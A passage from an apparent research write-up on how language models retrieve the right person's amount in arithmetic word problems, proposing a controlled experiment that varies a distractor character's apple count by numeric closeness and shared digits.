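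Unlike a preference that the text has replaced, an old amount is also still useful. The model needs Bob's 4 to calculate 4 + 3, even though 4 is no longer the correct answer. Reducing attention to old values, which repairs errors in the CICM conversations, could therefore cause errors in a gift story. A useful repair would have to direct attention to every number in the calculation and away from the others.

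Stories are closer to the replacement tasks when a sentence gives a new total, such as "Bob now has ten apples", or when the model writes out its reasoning. A model that writes "Bob has 7 apples" and later "Bob has 5 apples" then has to find the latest value among the older ones in its own text. The results on replacement suggest that this could become harder as the solution gets longer.

### Changing only how close the amounts are

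None of these studies varies only the closeness of different owners' amounts while keeping the rest of the story the same. Such an experiment would be simple. Suppose Alice has 65 apples and Bob has 40, and Alice gives Bob 17. Carol also has some apples but takes no part in the gift. Bob's correct final amount is always 57, so researchers can change Carol's amount without changing the problem:

| Carol's amount | Size compared with Bob's 40 | Edit distance from 40 | Answer if the model starts from Carol's amount |
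|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Close | 1 | 58 |
| 39 | Close | 2 | 56 |
| 90 | Far | 1 | 107 |
| 91 | Far | 2 | 108 |

If only the markers determine whose amount the model retrieves, it should use Carol's amount about equally often in all four versions. More errors with 41 and 39 would suggest that closeness in size matters, while more errors with 41 and 90 would suggest that shared digits do.

An answer of 58 could also come from a calculation that is off by one. Such errors should be about equally common whatever amount Carol has, so researchers could measure how often the model answers 58 when Carol has 90 or 91, and subtract that rate from the rate when she has 41.
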